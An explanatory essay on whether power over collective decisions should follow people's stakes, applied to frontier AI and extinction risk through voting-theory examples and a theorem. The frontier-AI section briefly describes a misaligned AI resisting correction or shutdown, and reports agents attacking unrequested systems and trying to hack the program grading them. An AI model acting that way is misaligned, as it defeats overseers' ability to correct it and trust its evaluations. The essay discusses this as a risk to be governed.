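# Stakes-proportional influence and equal stakes in human extinction

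## What stakes and influence mean here

Stakes-proportional influence is the idea in democratic theory that a person's power over a collective decision should be proportional to what that person stands to gain or lose from it. The main alternative is one person, one vote. The two rules give the same result when everyone has about the same amount at stake, and human extinction looks like the clearest such case, since it would kill everyone alive. This once academic case has become practical because some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause extinction, while it also makes some people rich and may put others out of work.

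Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021) has a simpler version of the problem. A billionaire who goes by T. R. McHooligan builds an enormous gun in Texas and fires sulfur into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Some regions get a milder climate or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. Texas does not object and the federal government barely notices, but foreign countries send spies and, in one case, soldiers. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the political theorists Fung and Gray (2024) borrow the story but imagine that the United States is well governed and that its people back the project because they have worked out that they would benefit overall. McHooligan would then have the consent of every voter with authority over Texas, but the people facing worse storms would still have no say.

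### Who gets a say

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under this principle, the whole world should have a say over McHooligan's gun. The Codex of Justinian, a late Roman compilation of law, contains an early version, the maxim that all must approve what touches all similarly. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, as a right to take part in any government whose decisions affect you.

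Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but Fung and Gray recount that he almost immediately listed what was odd about it. School policy and zoning policy affect different residents of the same city, so the electorate would have to change with the topic. People who pay more tax could claim more votes by arguing that taxes affect them more. A friend in Latin America had suggested to Dahl, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because of how US politics affects their countries.

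Later theorists disagree about whose decisions the principle covers. Dahl had governments in mind. Most of the contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce extend it to companies, philanthropies and even single individuals. Without some such extension, it would not cover McHooligan or an AI company. Theorists also disagree about what it takes to be affected. Robert Goodin counts anyone whose interests a decision might possibly affect, and concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. Others count only vital interests. A risk of extinction easily meets that standard, but it fits less well with a requirement that people actually be affected, because nobody would be left to consult after an extinction. Melissa Lane, writing about climate change in the same volume, treats exposure to a risk of harm as itself a way of being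 affected. Anyone who accepts that can apply the principle to AI before the harm occurs.

Anna Stilz, another contributor, doubts that a say is what affected people need most. A minority such as the Navajo can have all the votes it is due and still lose to the rest of the American electorate. The same problem applies to the gun, since a vote helps the storm-struck countries only if they have enough votes to win. Stilz also worries that outsiders with votes could override a community trying to govern itself by its own values.

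### How much say each person gets

Deciding who can vote doesn't settle how much each vote should count. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, note that theorists have given this second question much less attention, and that the claim that affected people should have a say is, by itself, compatible with many ways of weighting their votes.

Suppose three tenants, Ada, Ben and Cora, share a workshop. Ada, a carpenter, wants permission to run a saw in the afternoons, which would be worth $600 a month to her. The noise would cost Ben and Cora $100 a month each.

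A person's stake is how much better or worse off that person would be under one option than under another, whichever way the difference runs. Ada's stake is 600, and Ben and Cora have 100 each. A stake has a size but no direction, so the number 600 does not tell anyone how Ada will vote. (Dollars are only a convenience. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), a philosopher and an economist, mean by stakes the effect on a person's flourishing, which money tracks badly.)

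The constituency is the set of people entitled to a say in the decision, here the three tenants. A person's voting weight is the number of votes their ballot counts for. If every ballot counts for one vote, Ben and Cora outvote Ada two to one and the saw doesn't run. If weights are proportional to stakes, Ada outvotes them six to two and the saw runs. The second result follows from the proportionality principle, the view that people's power in a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it.

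If we add a neighbor across the yard, whom the noise would cost $50 a month, the all-affected principle includes that neighbor in the constituency. It does not determine whether the neighbor's ballot counts as one vote or half of one.

Angell and Huseby use an example with the same structure, repeated across three decisions. Suppose Ben also wants to run a kiln overnight and Cora wants the front window, and each request is worth $600 to the person making it and costs the other two $100 each. Equal votes would defeat all three requests, while weighted votes would pass them and leave each tenant $400 better off at the end of the month. This result depends on each tenant making one of the requests, and Angell and Huseby concede that many real cases will not work out as well. If all three requests were Ada's, weighted votes would give her $1,800 and leave Ben and Cora $300 worse off each.

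For the purpose of designing a voting rule, influence means formal power over a decision, such as a vote or a veto. If Ada persuades Ben over lunch, the saw may win, but Ada still has the same number of votes. Fung and Gray use the word more broadly, to include speaking at a council meeting, marching, and writing an opinion piece. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the narrower meaning because they see nothing unfair in persuading a voter with good reasons and good evidence, which affects the decision through the voter's own power. They object to bribes, threats, manipulation and the influence of mere fame, and want societies to remove or counteract these as far as possible, so that the question of fair shares concerns only formal power.

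A voter's share of the votes can also differ from their control over the result. With six votes out of eight, Ada has three quarters of the votes but decides every outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the opposite case, in which one voter with a single vote faces three voters with two votes each. A majority takes four of the seven votes. Any two of the bigger voters reach four without help, and one of them plus the small voter makes only three, so the small voter can never change the result. This gap between share and control matters much less in large electorates, and the constituency here might be all of humanity.

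### Frontier AI and the fear of extinction

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" separates them from software built for one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term to systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code, making images and answering expert-level science questions. The leading companies' stated goal is even more general AI that can do anything a human can do, according to *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

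The fear of extinction starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They have no reliable way to check afterwards what the finished system will pursue in situations unlike its training. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues something its makers did not intend. Even without malice, a misaligned system much more capable than people would have a reason to stop them from correcting it or switching it off, since either would get in the way of its goal, and that goal might also require the land, energy and materials that people need to live.

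MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without such risks.

The people running the companies share this worry. The best-known evidence is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the leaders of three of the main companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement is short enough that people with very different expectations could sign it.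 It includes no probability, no account of how extinction would happen, and nothing about who should decide what to do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) has since made Amodei's position more specific, giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand them. Second, in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. Amodei's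 argument for how it could get that bad relies on AI growing more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the right choices by builders and governments can make the risks of AI very small, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

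### Who decides today

For the most part, companies decide how to manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve of them published or updated documents describing their plans in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

In the United States, the government has so far mostly left it that way. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact under which they are to have "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super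 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to commend working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Investors also influence the decision because they fund it. Basu noted that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

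The arrangement may not last. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that government be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In November Amodei outlined a law with required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, but still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting company heads set the terms, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

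Little in these plans would give the people affected a vote. Risk assessments and evaluators come closer to what Fung and Gray describe as a passive form of influence, weaker than a vote, in which decision makers must review how their choices affect others. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how the technology "is used", but this leaves open whether society should also have a say in what gets built, and how large a say each person should have.

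### An equal risk and unequal everything else

If a misaligned system killed everyone, a shareholder in San Francisco and a farmer in Malawi would both die. Their stakes in that outcome look the same, which seems to justify giving them an equal say.

Short of extinction, people's stakes in AI differ widely. A shareholder may make a fortune, someone with an incurable disease may live to see a treatment, a translator may lose a career, and a family beside a new data center may get mostly the noise. Even the use of AI varies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 over half the population used it in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These differences seem to justify giving some people more say than others.

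But anyone who votes on whether to build a stronger model votes on the risk of extinction, the fortunes, the treatments and the lost jobs together, with one ballot that must be given some weight. The Roman maxim covers what touches all similarly. A stronger model would touch everyone, but whether it would touch them similarly depends on which of its effects one counts, and how heavily.

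## A proposal to share power by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Equal power is then the special case in which stakes are equal, whereas most theories of democracy start from equal power and treat departures from it as exceptions. A strong opinion does not count as a stake, so someone who is furious about a decision that will barely affect them would get almost no say in it.

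They offer the proportionality principle as a guideline rather than a blueprint, and care more that power increases with stakes than that the two are exactly proportional. They suspect that the principle mostly brings theory closer to what democracies already do, which would make it much less radical than it sounds.

### Practices the principle might explain

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's best example is local government. If democracy simply meant equal power for all citizens, every important vote would be open to all the world's citizens. They observe that every election so far has in effect used unequal weights, usually one vote for each insider and zero for everyone else. An egalitarian therefore needs a separate theory of who the insiders are. The proportionality principle determines both who gets a vote and how much power they have, since a person with no stake gets none and a person with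 any stake gets some.

Real boundaries fit this pattern only loosely. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) gives the example of Stockholm, which held a referendum in 2006 on a congestion tax for driving in the inner city. About 53% of the city's voters said yes. Commuters from outside would also pay, and 14 of the 25 surrounding municipalities held their own votes, in which about 60% said no. Across all the ballots, 52.5% were against the tax, but it went ahead. Even the pooled count falls short of proportionality, because it gives a daily commuter the same weight as a resident without a car and leaves out the 11 municipalities that held no vote.

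Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that the principle "cries out for" some kind of world government, because many issues now have worldwide consequences. They don't describe its form. If it resembled existing unions of states, national delegates would cast the votes, and someone would have to decide how many votes each delegate gets. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson 2006) works out which voting rule gives the people of such a union the greatest total expected benefit. The rule weights the delegates' votes and keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold.

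Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that individual rights and votes both follow from the principle that power should be proportional to stakes, although rights seem to limit democracy by stopping majorities from getting what they want. The stake in what you believe, where you live and whether someone may beat you is yours, so you should have the power to decide. When an activity harms other people, as pollution does, they gain a stake in it and the right to do it becomes narrower.

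This works less well when other people have a lot to lose from a choice that still seems to be yours. The philosopher Robert Nozick's example is a woman choosing among suitors, and Berndt Rasmussen's version has a single suitor, Adam. If Adam stood to gain more from the marriage than she stood to lose, he would outvote her under voting by stakes, and she would have to marry him. Berndt Rasmussen suggests that a threat to her autonomy could cancel Adam's stake. That gives the right answer, but only by putting her right to refuse ahead of the stakes.

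Minorities have a similar problem when a majority that hardly cares imposes a heavy loss on them. Judicial review, second legislative chambers and vote trading reduce this problem, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey see them as rough ways of giving more power to people with larger stakes. Low turnout can have the same effect by accident. If 60% of the electorate has little at stake and 40% has a lot, the minority wins once more than a third of the majority stays home. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) proposes a deliberate method for two successive votes, in which everyone votes both times but a person's weight in the second vote depends on the outcome of the first. Nobody has to measure stakes, though the losers of the first vote may not be the people with most at stake in the second.

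Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle beyond governments. They think that any decision raises the question of who should make it, and they count the capitalist firm among the places where power most often fails to match stakes. A common reply is that people who dislike how a firm treats them can leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that leaving a job usually means giving up a great deal. The reply doesn't work for a risk of human extinction, because nobody could escape it by leaving.

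On the whole, these practices support using the principle to decide who can vote better than they support using it to decide how much each vote should count. Nearly all of them simply include or exclude people, with shareholder votes as the main exception. Berndt Rasmussen, who defends weighted voting, concedes that rules sensitive to how much people are affected are rather unusual in real life.

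### Respect, autonomy and results

Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think the principle is obvious enough to stand on its own, so they sketch three supports for it.

The first is equal respect, the usual argument for one person, one vote. If we owe each other equal respect, our shared institutions should give equal consideration to everyone's interests, and equal votes seem to follow. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this last step tacitly assumes roughly equal stakes. Where stakes are plainly unequal, equal votes put the people most affected at the mercy of people barely affected, and that looks disrespectful. They add that respect comes in degrees. A national government that settled every town's local questions would treat all towns equally, but would show each less respect than one that let the towns decide.

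A related argument appeals to autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. People have more autonomy when they decide matters that concern only themselves. By extension, when a matter concerns several people, they have more autonomy overall if those with the most at stake have the most power. If everyone had equal power over everything, they would have equal autonomy but very little of it, because the collective would decide every detail of each person's life.

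The remaining support is about results. Under certain assumptions, voting by stakes picks the best of the available options, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a small theorem to that effect. (Angell and Huseby think this way of weighting votes is open to serious objections and prefer another.)

### The theorem

Let I(x) be how well one person's interests fare under option x, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Let f be a curve that always rises but gets flatter, like the square root. If we add up f(I(x)) for everyone instead of I(x), a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers call such a view prioritarian. With the square root, a person who moves from 1 to 4 gains 3 units of well-being and adds 1 to the total. A person who moves from 16 to 25 gains 9 units but also adds 1.

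In a vote between x and y, each person's ballot gets the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its sign. The theorem is that if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, weighted majority voting ranks the options in the same order as the prioritarian sum does. The proof takes three lines:

1. If x beats y, the people who voted for x have more total weight than the people who voted for y.
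2. Each person's weight is the size of their own gain or loss as measured by f, so the gains from choosing x over y add up to more than the losses.
3. The sum of f(I(x)) over everyone is therefore greater than the sum of f(I(y)).

Because every option has a single total, separate votes can't produce the cycles that are possible under simple majority rule. In such a cycle, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so every option loses to another.

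Brighouse and Fleurbaey are modest about this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule using only people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and economists have long known that comparing the sizes of different people's gains and losses avoids the problem. Earlier writers had mostly left that comparison to an imaginary planner, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey put it into the ballots.

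The theorem also doesn't help choose f or decide what counts as a person's interests. Berndt Rasmussen shows that much the same proof works if everyone's gains count equally. With a different definition of stakes, it works if the aim is to lift as many people as possible above some threshold of well-being. So people who disagree about what makes an outcome good will disagree about the weights too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and say that the measure of stakes should come from a theory of social justice, because votes weighted by any other measure would sometimes work against justice. On a prioritarian measure, a poor person would often have more votes than a rich one facing the same change in well-being. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave open whether weighting votes this way would be a good remedy in an unequal society.

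### Three voters and three proposals

Suppose three voters face three proposals. Each proposal is worth +5 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two. (Read the numbers as differences already measured by f.)

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | One vote each | Votes by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +5 | −2 | −2 | fails 1 to 2 | passes 5 to 4 |
| Proposal 2 | −2 | +5 | −2 | fails 1 to 2 | passes 5 to 4 |
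| Proposal 3 | −2 | −2 | +5 | fails 1 to 2 | passes 5 to 4 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | | |

If each person has one vote, all three proposals fail and everybody ends up with 0, although everybody would have had +1 if all three had passed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this the paradox of the referenda. Separate votes can produce a package that every voter considers worse than the opposite package. On each question, a different majority with little at stake outvotes someone with a lot at stake.

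The three workshop tenants had the same problem with a wider margin, but the narrow margin here makes it easier to see that weighting doesn't always let minorities win. If each proposal brought its main beneficiary 3 instead of 5, the weighted vote would reject each one by 4 to 3. That would be the right result, because passing all three would leave everybody at −1.

A milder version of the problem can occur even when every issue matters equally to every voter. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give a case with five voters and three issues. Two voters say yes to everything, and each of the other three says yes to just one issue, a different one for each voter. Yes wins every issue by three to two, but three of the five voters disagree with most of the result. Baharav and colleagues prove that when voters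 also differ over which issues matter most, the distance between the issue-by-issue result and any package a majority would support can grow arbitrarily large. The reversal can't happen if the majorities average at least three quarters, with each vote weighted by how much the issue matters to that voter. In the three-voter example, the winning "no" votes have only four ninths of that weight.

It is harder to say how often real ballots go wrong like this. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined the choices of 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters on the 28 propositions of the 1990 California ballot, and found that no voter had been on the winning side of all 28. But 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations of answers, so it would be surprising if many voters had matched the winning one. The finding also doesn't show that the results left people worse off, which would depend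 on how much each proposition mattered to each voter.

The three voters have alternatives to weighted votes. They could vote on the whole package, which would pass unanimously if somebody thought to propose it. They could also trade votes. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that trading rules out outcomes that every voter ranks last, though their cases involve voters whose view on one issue depends on what happens with another. But two voters can also trade at the expense of the third. If voters 1 and 2 support each other's proposals and let the third one fail, they get +3 each and voter 3 gets −4. Weighted voting passes all three proposals without bargaining, if someone knows the stakes.

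### Voters with other motives

The theorem assumes that people vote in their own interest, and many don't. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect little trouble from voters who care about the common good, and Berndt Rasmussen explains why. If everyone votes selfishly, the better option wins. Each person who switches to voting for whatever is best overall either keeps the same vote or moves it to the option that was already winning. For example, if voter 2 notices that proposal 1 does more good than harm and backs it, the proposal passes by 7 to 2.

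Complete selflessness is more dangerous. If voter 1 considers only the other two voters' interests and votes against proposal 1, it fails by 9 to 0, although it would have done more good than harm. Voting for the sake of one's family, or by mistake, can spoil the result in the same way. Only voters on the side with more at stake can do this damage, though. If voter 2 misjudges proposal 1 and votes for it, the better option wins by a larger margin.

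Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that public discussion will correct many factual mistakes. They see nothing wrong with people voting according to whatever conflicting beliefs remain about a policy's effects, as long as those beliefs are reasonably informed.

### Size without direction

A stake is the difference between a person's prospects under two options. For example, a farmer in one of the countries that would get worse storms from T. R. McHooligan's sulfur gun might have prospects of 10 with no gun, 1 with a gun that starts firing in two years, and 0 with a gun that starts now. The farmer would have 10 at stake between no gun and a gun now, and 9 between no gun and a later gun, but only 1 between a later gun and a gun now.

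Averaging these would give the farmer a weight of nearly 7 on all three questions. Suppose the only other voter would be better off by 3 with a gun now than with one later. On that question the farmer should lose by 3 to 1, but with the averaged weight the farmer would win easily. This is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a separate measurement for every pair of options, although they admit this can be tedious. The same people can therefore have very different weights in a ballot on whether to build something and a ballot on when to build it.

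Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even officials who know precisely how much everyone has at stake can't skip the vote and add up the stakes, because they need the vote to learn which option each person favors. Town officials may know that a bypass matters enormously to shopkeepers on the old main road without knowing whether the shopkeepers fear losing passing customers or look forward to a quieter street.

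In Berndt Rasmussen's more careful breakdown, officials trying to find the best option directly would have to know which option is better for each person and by how much, compare those amounts between people, and add them up. To hand out votes, they need only know the amounts and compare them, because voters indicate which option is better for them and the adding happens when the ballots are counted.

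With a prioritarian f, the size of a person's stake can't be fully separated from the direction of the change. For someone now at 4, the square-root curve gives a stake of about 0.65 for a rise to 7 and a stake of 1 for a fall to 1, though both are changes of 3 units. An official who knew the person's current position and the size of the change would still need to know its direction to set the exact weight. The difference is small when the change is small relative to the person's current position, and it disappears if everyone's gains count equally.

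### Why experts get no extra votes

John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people several votes each because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this, even though they don't object to unequal votes as such. Technical knowledge helps a person judge whether a policy will achieve its aims, but it doesn't give that person a right to represent other people's interests, or much reason to advance them. Experts are still free to persuade other voters.

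Moral competence, the ability to recognize and act on one's own interests and other people's, is harder to dismiss, since almost everyone accepts that small children shouldn't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a threshold, with no distinctions of competence above it. An age limit works for children because age is public and everyone starts out below the limit, so it carries no stigma. Ranking adults by competence would be endlessly controversial, and an official low grade would hurt the people who received it. They also think that taking the vote away from convicted criminals is usually unjustified, because prisoners keep a stake in many political decisions, especially those that will affect them after release. People who can't represent themselves would keep their share of power through trustees.

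Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow one exception to their rule that expertise should not earn extra votes. If everyone in a group wants the same thing and they disagree only about how to get it, giving the better informed more votes may be acceptable. Berndt Rasmussen describes modern rules that weight each person's vote by the probability that the person is right. Extinction risk from AI only partly fits the exception. Nearly everyone wants to survive, and some people know much more than others about whether a given model is dangerous. But people stand to gain different things from the model, so even those who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether to accept it. When interests diverge in this way, Brighouse and Fleurbaey want experts to use their knowledge in the discussion but not to get extra votes.

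### Equal stakes, equal votes

In an example from Berndt Rasmussen, Abby and Beth want to eat out tonight, and Charlie wants to stay in. All three have the same amount at stake, so each gets one vote and they go out.

The dinner is an instance of a general rule. When everyone's vote has the same weight, weighted majority voting becomes one person, one vote. This lets Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend equal votes in national elections. They think it reasonable to suppose that all citizens have comparable stakes in the important decisions such elections settle, though they don't try to measure those stakes.

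Stakes can be comparable without being identical. If 60% of voters favor an option, a simple majority picks the wrong one only when the average stake among the other 40% is more than 1.5 times the majority's. In a 51 to 49 vote, a difference of just over 4% is enough. The principle would give everyone alive an equal vote on a risk of extinction if everyone had the same amount at stake in the decision on the ballot.

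## The case for equal votes and other rival rules

Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend equal votes only where stakes are roughly equal. Many democratic theorists would insist on equal votes whatever the stakes, and those who think stakes matter disagree about how to allocate votes according to them.

Angell and Huseby weight each ballot by how much the decision affects the voter, and treat each decision separately. In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) would give everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take their measure of stakes from a theory of justice. Under equal influence, each person has one vote and nobody measures stakes.

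The example of the workshop tenants shows how much these rules can differ. In one version, each tenant makes one request, which is worth $600 a month to that tenant and costs the other two $100 each. In another version, Ada makes all three requests.

| Rule | One request each | All three requests are Ada's |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by effect, one decision at a time | all pass, 6 to 2 | all pass, 6 to 2 |
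| Same total for everyone, spread by stakes | all pass, 0.75 to 0.25 | all fail, 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Stakes measured by a theory of justice | all pass, if the tenants are about equally well off | all pass, on the same condition |
| Equal influence | all fail, 1 to 2 | all fail, 1 to 2 |

The fractions arise because each tenant has a single vote to divide. With one request each, Ada has 600 of her 800 at stake in the saw, so she spends three quarters of her vote there. When all three requests are hers, everyone cares equally about each one and spends a third of a vote on it, and Ada loses three times. (She would do better to put her whole vote on the saw and give up on the rest, unless Ben and Cora saw it coming.)

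Equal totals therefore avoid the loss that equal votes cause in the first version. In the second, they protect Ben and Cora, but the workshop as a whole forgoes $1,200.

### One decision at a time

Angell and Huseby call their rule the independent proportionality criterion. To apply it, someone first has to work out how far a decision affects each person. That depends on how many of the person's interests the decision touches, how much those interests matter to the person, and how far the decision helps or harms each of them. An interest in hurting other people doesn't count. If the effect on person *i* is aᵢ, that person's share of the votes is

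aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

For the saw, Ada's share is 600/800, or three quarters. "Independent" means that her votes on the kiln or the window don't change this share.

The justification is again autonomy. When a decision has to be collective, the people it affects should at least be its co-authors. Angell and Huseby ask readers to imagine the reverse rule, under which people would get less say the more a decision affected them. Almost anyone would find that perverse. They think it is also a defect to give a person the same say over a decision that could ruin their life as over one that would improve it imperceptibly. But the comparison doesn't fully support their view, because a defender of equal votes can reject the reverse rule simply for being unequal.

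They don't want to maximize autonomy, though. They would refuse to take the vote away from a few people even if doing so made many others freer, because everyone has equal moral worth. Berndt Rasmussen supports similar weights on the ground that they produce the most well-being, a justification that protects less against such trades.

People often care about taking part in their country's decisions, even those that hardly affect them otherwise, and Angell and Huseby count this as an interest too. If most citizens care about it to a similar degree, it gives all of them some stake in every national vote, which makes the weights more equal.

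### Would the rich collect votes?

Someone who owns land, factories and shares has something to gain or lose from a great many decisions. Goodin and Tanasoca object that giving such people more votes would contradict "the equalizing impulse at the heart of democratic egalitarianism", which in their view requires everyone's votes to be equally consequential. (They also compare extra interests to expensive tastes.)

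Angell and Huseby reply that property is only one kind of interest. When an investor wants to build a factory, many other people may want the same place for housing, recreation or wildlife. Angell and Huseby also hold that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life could therefore outvote a billionaire with a large sum at stake.

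This is a good answer about any single decision, but a weaker one about total influence across decisions. A billionaire with modest stakes in a thousand decisions would get some votes in all of them, and under an independent rule nobody adds these up. Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would have more influence overall than some poor people. They accept this because the same would be true of anyone with many or strong interests, rich or not.

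### Albert and Brita

The equal quantum criterion is Angell and Huseby's name for the rule that everyone gets the same total number of votes. It began as a puzzle about dual citizens. Goodin and Tanasoca ask why some people may vote in two countries if voting twice in one election is wrong. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015) repeats a comparison with a law that would let a Texan living in Pennsylvania vote in both states, while a native Pennsylvanian voted only once. Most people would find the law unfair. One remedy would be to let everyone vote in every election, which Goodin and Tanasoca admit is visionary. The other is to have people with interests in several places cast fractions of a vote in each, adding up to the same total for everyone.

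The fractions have to reflect how powerful each place is, since a vote in a powerful country gives its holder more power over the world. In Angell and Huseby's counterexample, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and they have about equal control over their own lives. But France has nuclear weapons and more influence abroad, so Albert's vote uses up more of his total. Both then fall in love with someone in Australia and start to care about Australian border and citizenship rules. To keep the totals equal, Albert's vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's, although the rules matter just as much to him. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism, a concern with equal shares for their own sake, regardless of what the shares do for people's lives.

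Albert could give up part of his French vote to get more say in Australia, but then he would have less say at home than Brita has.

The example is somewhat slanted, because Angell and Huseby assume for simplicity that at the start only Sweden's decisions affect Brita. This removes the main reason to object to Albert's extra power. In reality, French foreign policy affects Swedes. Even so, the obvious remedy would be to give Brita some say in France, since shrinking Albert's vote in Australia would not help her.

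One practical advantage of the equal quantum is that officials wouldn't have to measure anyone's stakes, because voters would do it themselves when they divided their votes. Angell and Huseby grant this but set it aside, since Goodin and Tanasoca offer the rule as an ideal, not a workable compromise. The advantage may matter more to people who have to run a vote.

### Who decides what justice requires?

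Angell and Huseby's best objection to Brighouse and Fleurbaey is that people disagree about justice, and democracies settle such disagreements by voting. If officials use one theory of justice to set the weights of votes, they settle the matter before anyone votes, and even people who agree with the theory never get to choose it. If everyone already agreed about justice, there would be much less to vote on.

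This problem is hard to avoid completely. People could vote on which theory to use, but somebody would have to set the weights for that vote as well. Angell and Huseby face a milder version, since they need a ruling on which interests are too offensive to count and on how much extra the autonomy of the less autonomous should matter. People will disagree about the principle for distributing autonomy too, even if Angell and Huseby are right that it is different from a theory of distributive justice.

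They also worry that a voter's mistakes could increase that voter's influence. Suppose a badly off voter with a mistaken ideal of justice helps elect a president whose policies leave that voter even worse off. The voter then gets more weight at the next election and helps reelect the same president. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people vote for the option that is better for them.

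Another of Angell and Huseby's objections is mistaken because Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure a person's stake by the decision's impact on that person's advantage. The weight in their theorem is therefore zero for anyone whose advantage the decision doesn't change. Angell and Huseby instead take a person's stake to be the gap between how well off the person is and how well off they ought to be. They object that someone slightly worse off than justice requires would then get a bigger vote than someone who has everything they are entitled to, even if the decision barely affected the first person and could wreck the second person's plans.

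With the square-root curve, a well-off person who would fall from 100 to 64 gets a weight of 10 − 8 = 2. A somewhat worse-off person who would fall from 81 to 80 gets about 0.06, so the person with more to lose has about 36 times as many votes. The theorem's weights also differ between two equally well-off people when the decision affects one far more than the other, contrary to a related objection that they would get equal votes. If both start at 100 and one would fall to 64 and the other to 99, the ratio of their votes is about 40 to 1.

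The remaining part of the charge is that a small effect on a very badly off person can count as much as a large effect on a rich one. A fall from 1 to 0 has the same weight as a fall from 100 to 81, and a curve that flattened faster would make the difference more extreme. This is what giving priority to the worse off means. Angell and Huseby can't easily object to it, because they rely on a similar priority to keep billionaires from winning.

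### Equal votes as a public sign of equality

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano bases democracy on public equality, the idea that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. People disagree about justice and the common good, and their judgment is biased toward their own experience and interests. Someone who disagrees with a policy therefore has little reason to be reassured when officials say it gives everyone's interests their due, but they can check whether they have an equal vote. Because Christiano derives basic rights and an economic minimum from the same principle, he can also explain why a majority has no authority to take them away.

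Brighouse and Fleurbaey think his appeal to equal consideration of interests supports their own principle better, for the same reason that equal respect does. They say less about whether people could see that weighted votes were fair. Ranking adults by stakes might be nearly as hard to defend in public as ranking them by moral competence, which they reject, although a low ranking for stakes would be less insulting.

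The disagreement is limited because Christiano thinks equal votes are fair only when a group's members have roughly equal stakes in its decisions taken together, a condition he calls sharing a common world. Individual issues may matter more to some members than to others, as long as the differences roughly balance out. He thinks fellow citizens meet this condition but people in different countries mostly do not, so he is doubtful about global democracy.

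The workshop example is a problem for this condition. When each tenant makes one request, their overall stakes are equal, at 800 each over the three decisions. Equal votes still defeat all three requests and leave every tenant worse off than weighted votes would. Christiano's best reply is probably that an equal vote is worth having for what it expresses, even when it makes the voters worse off.

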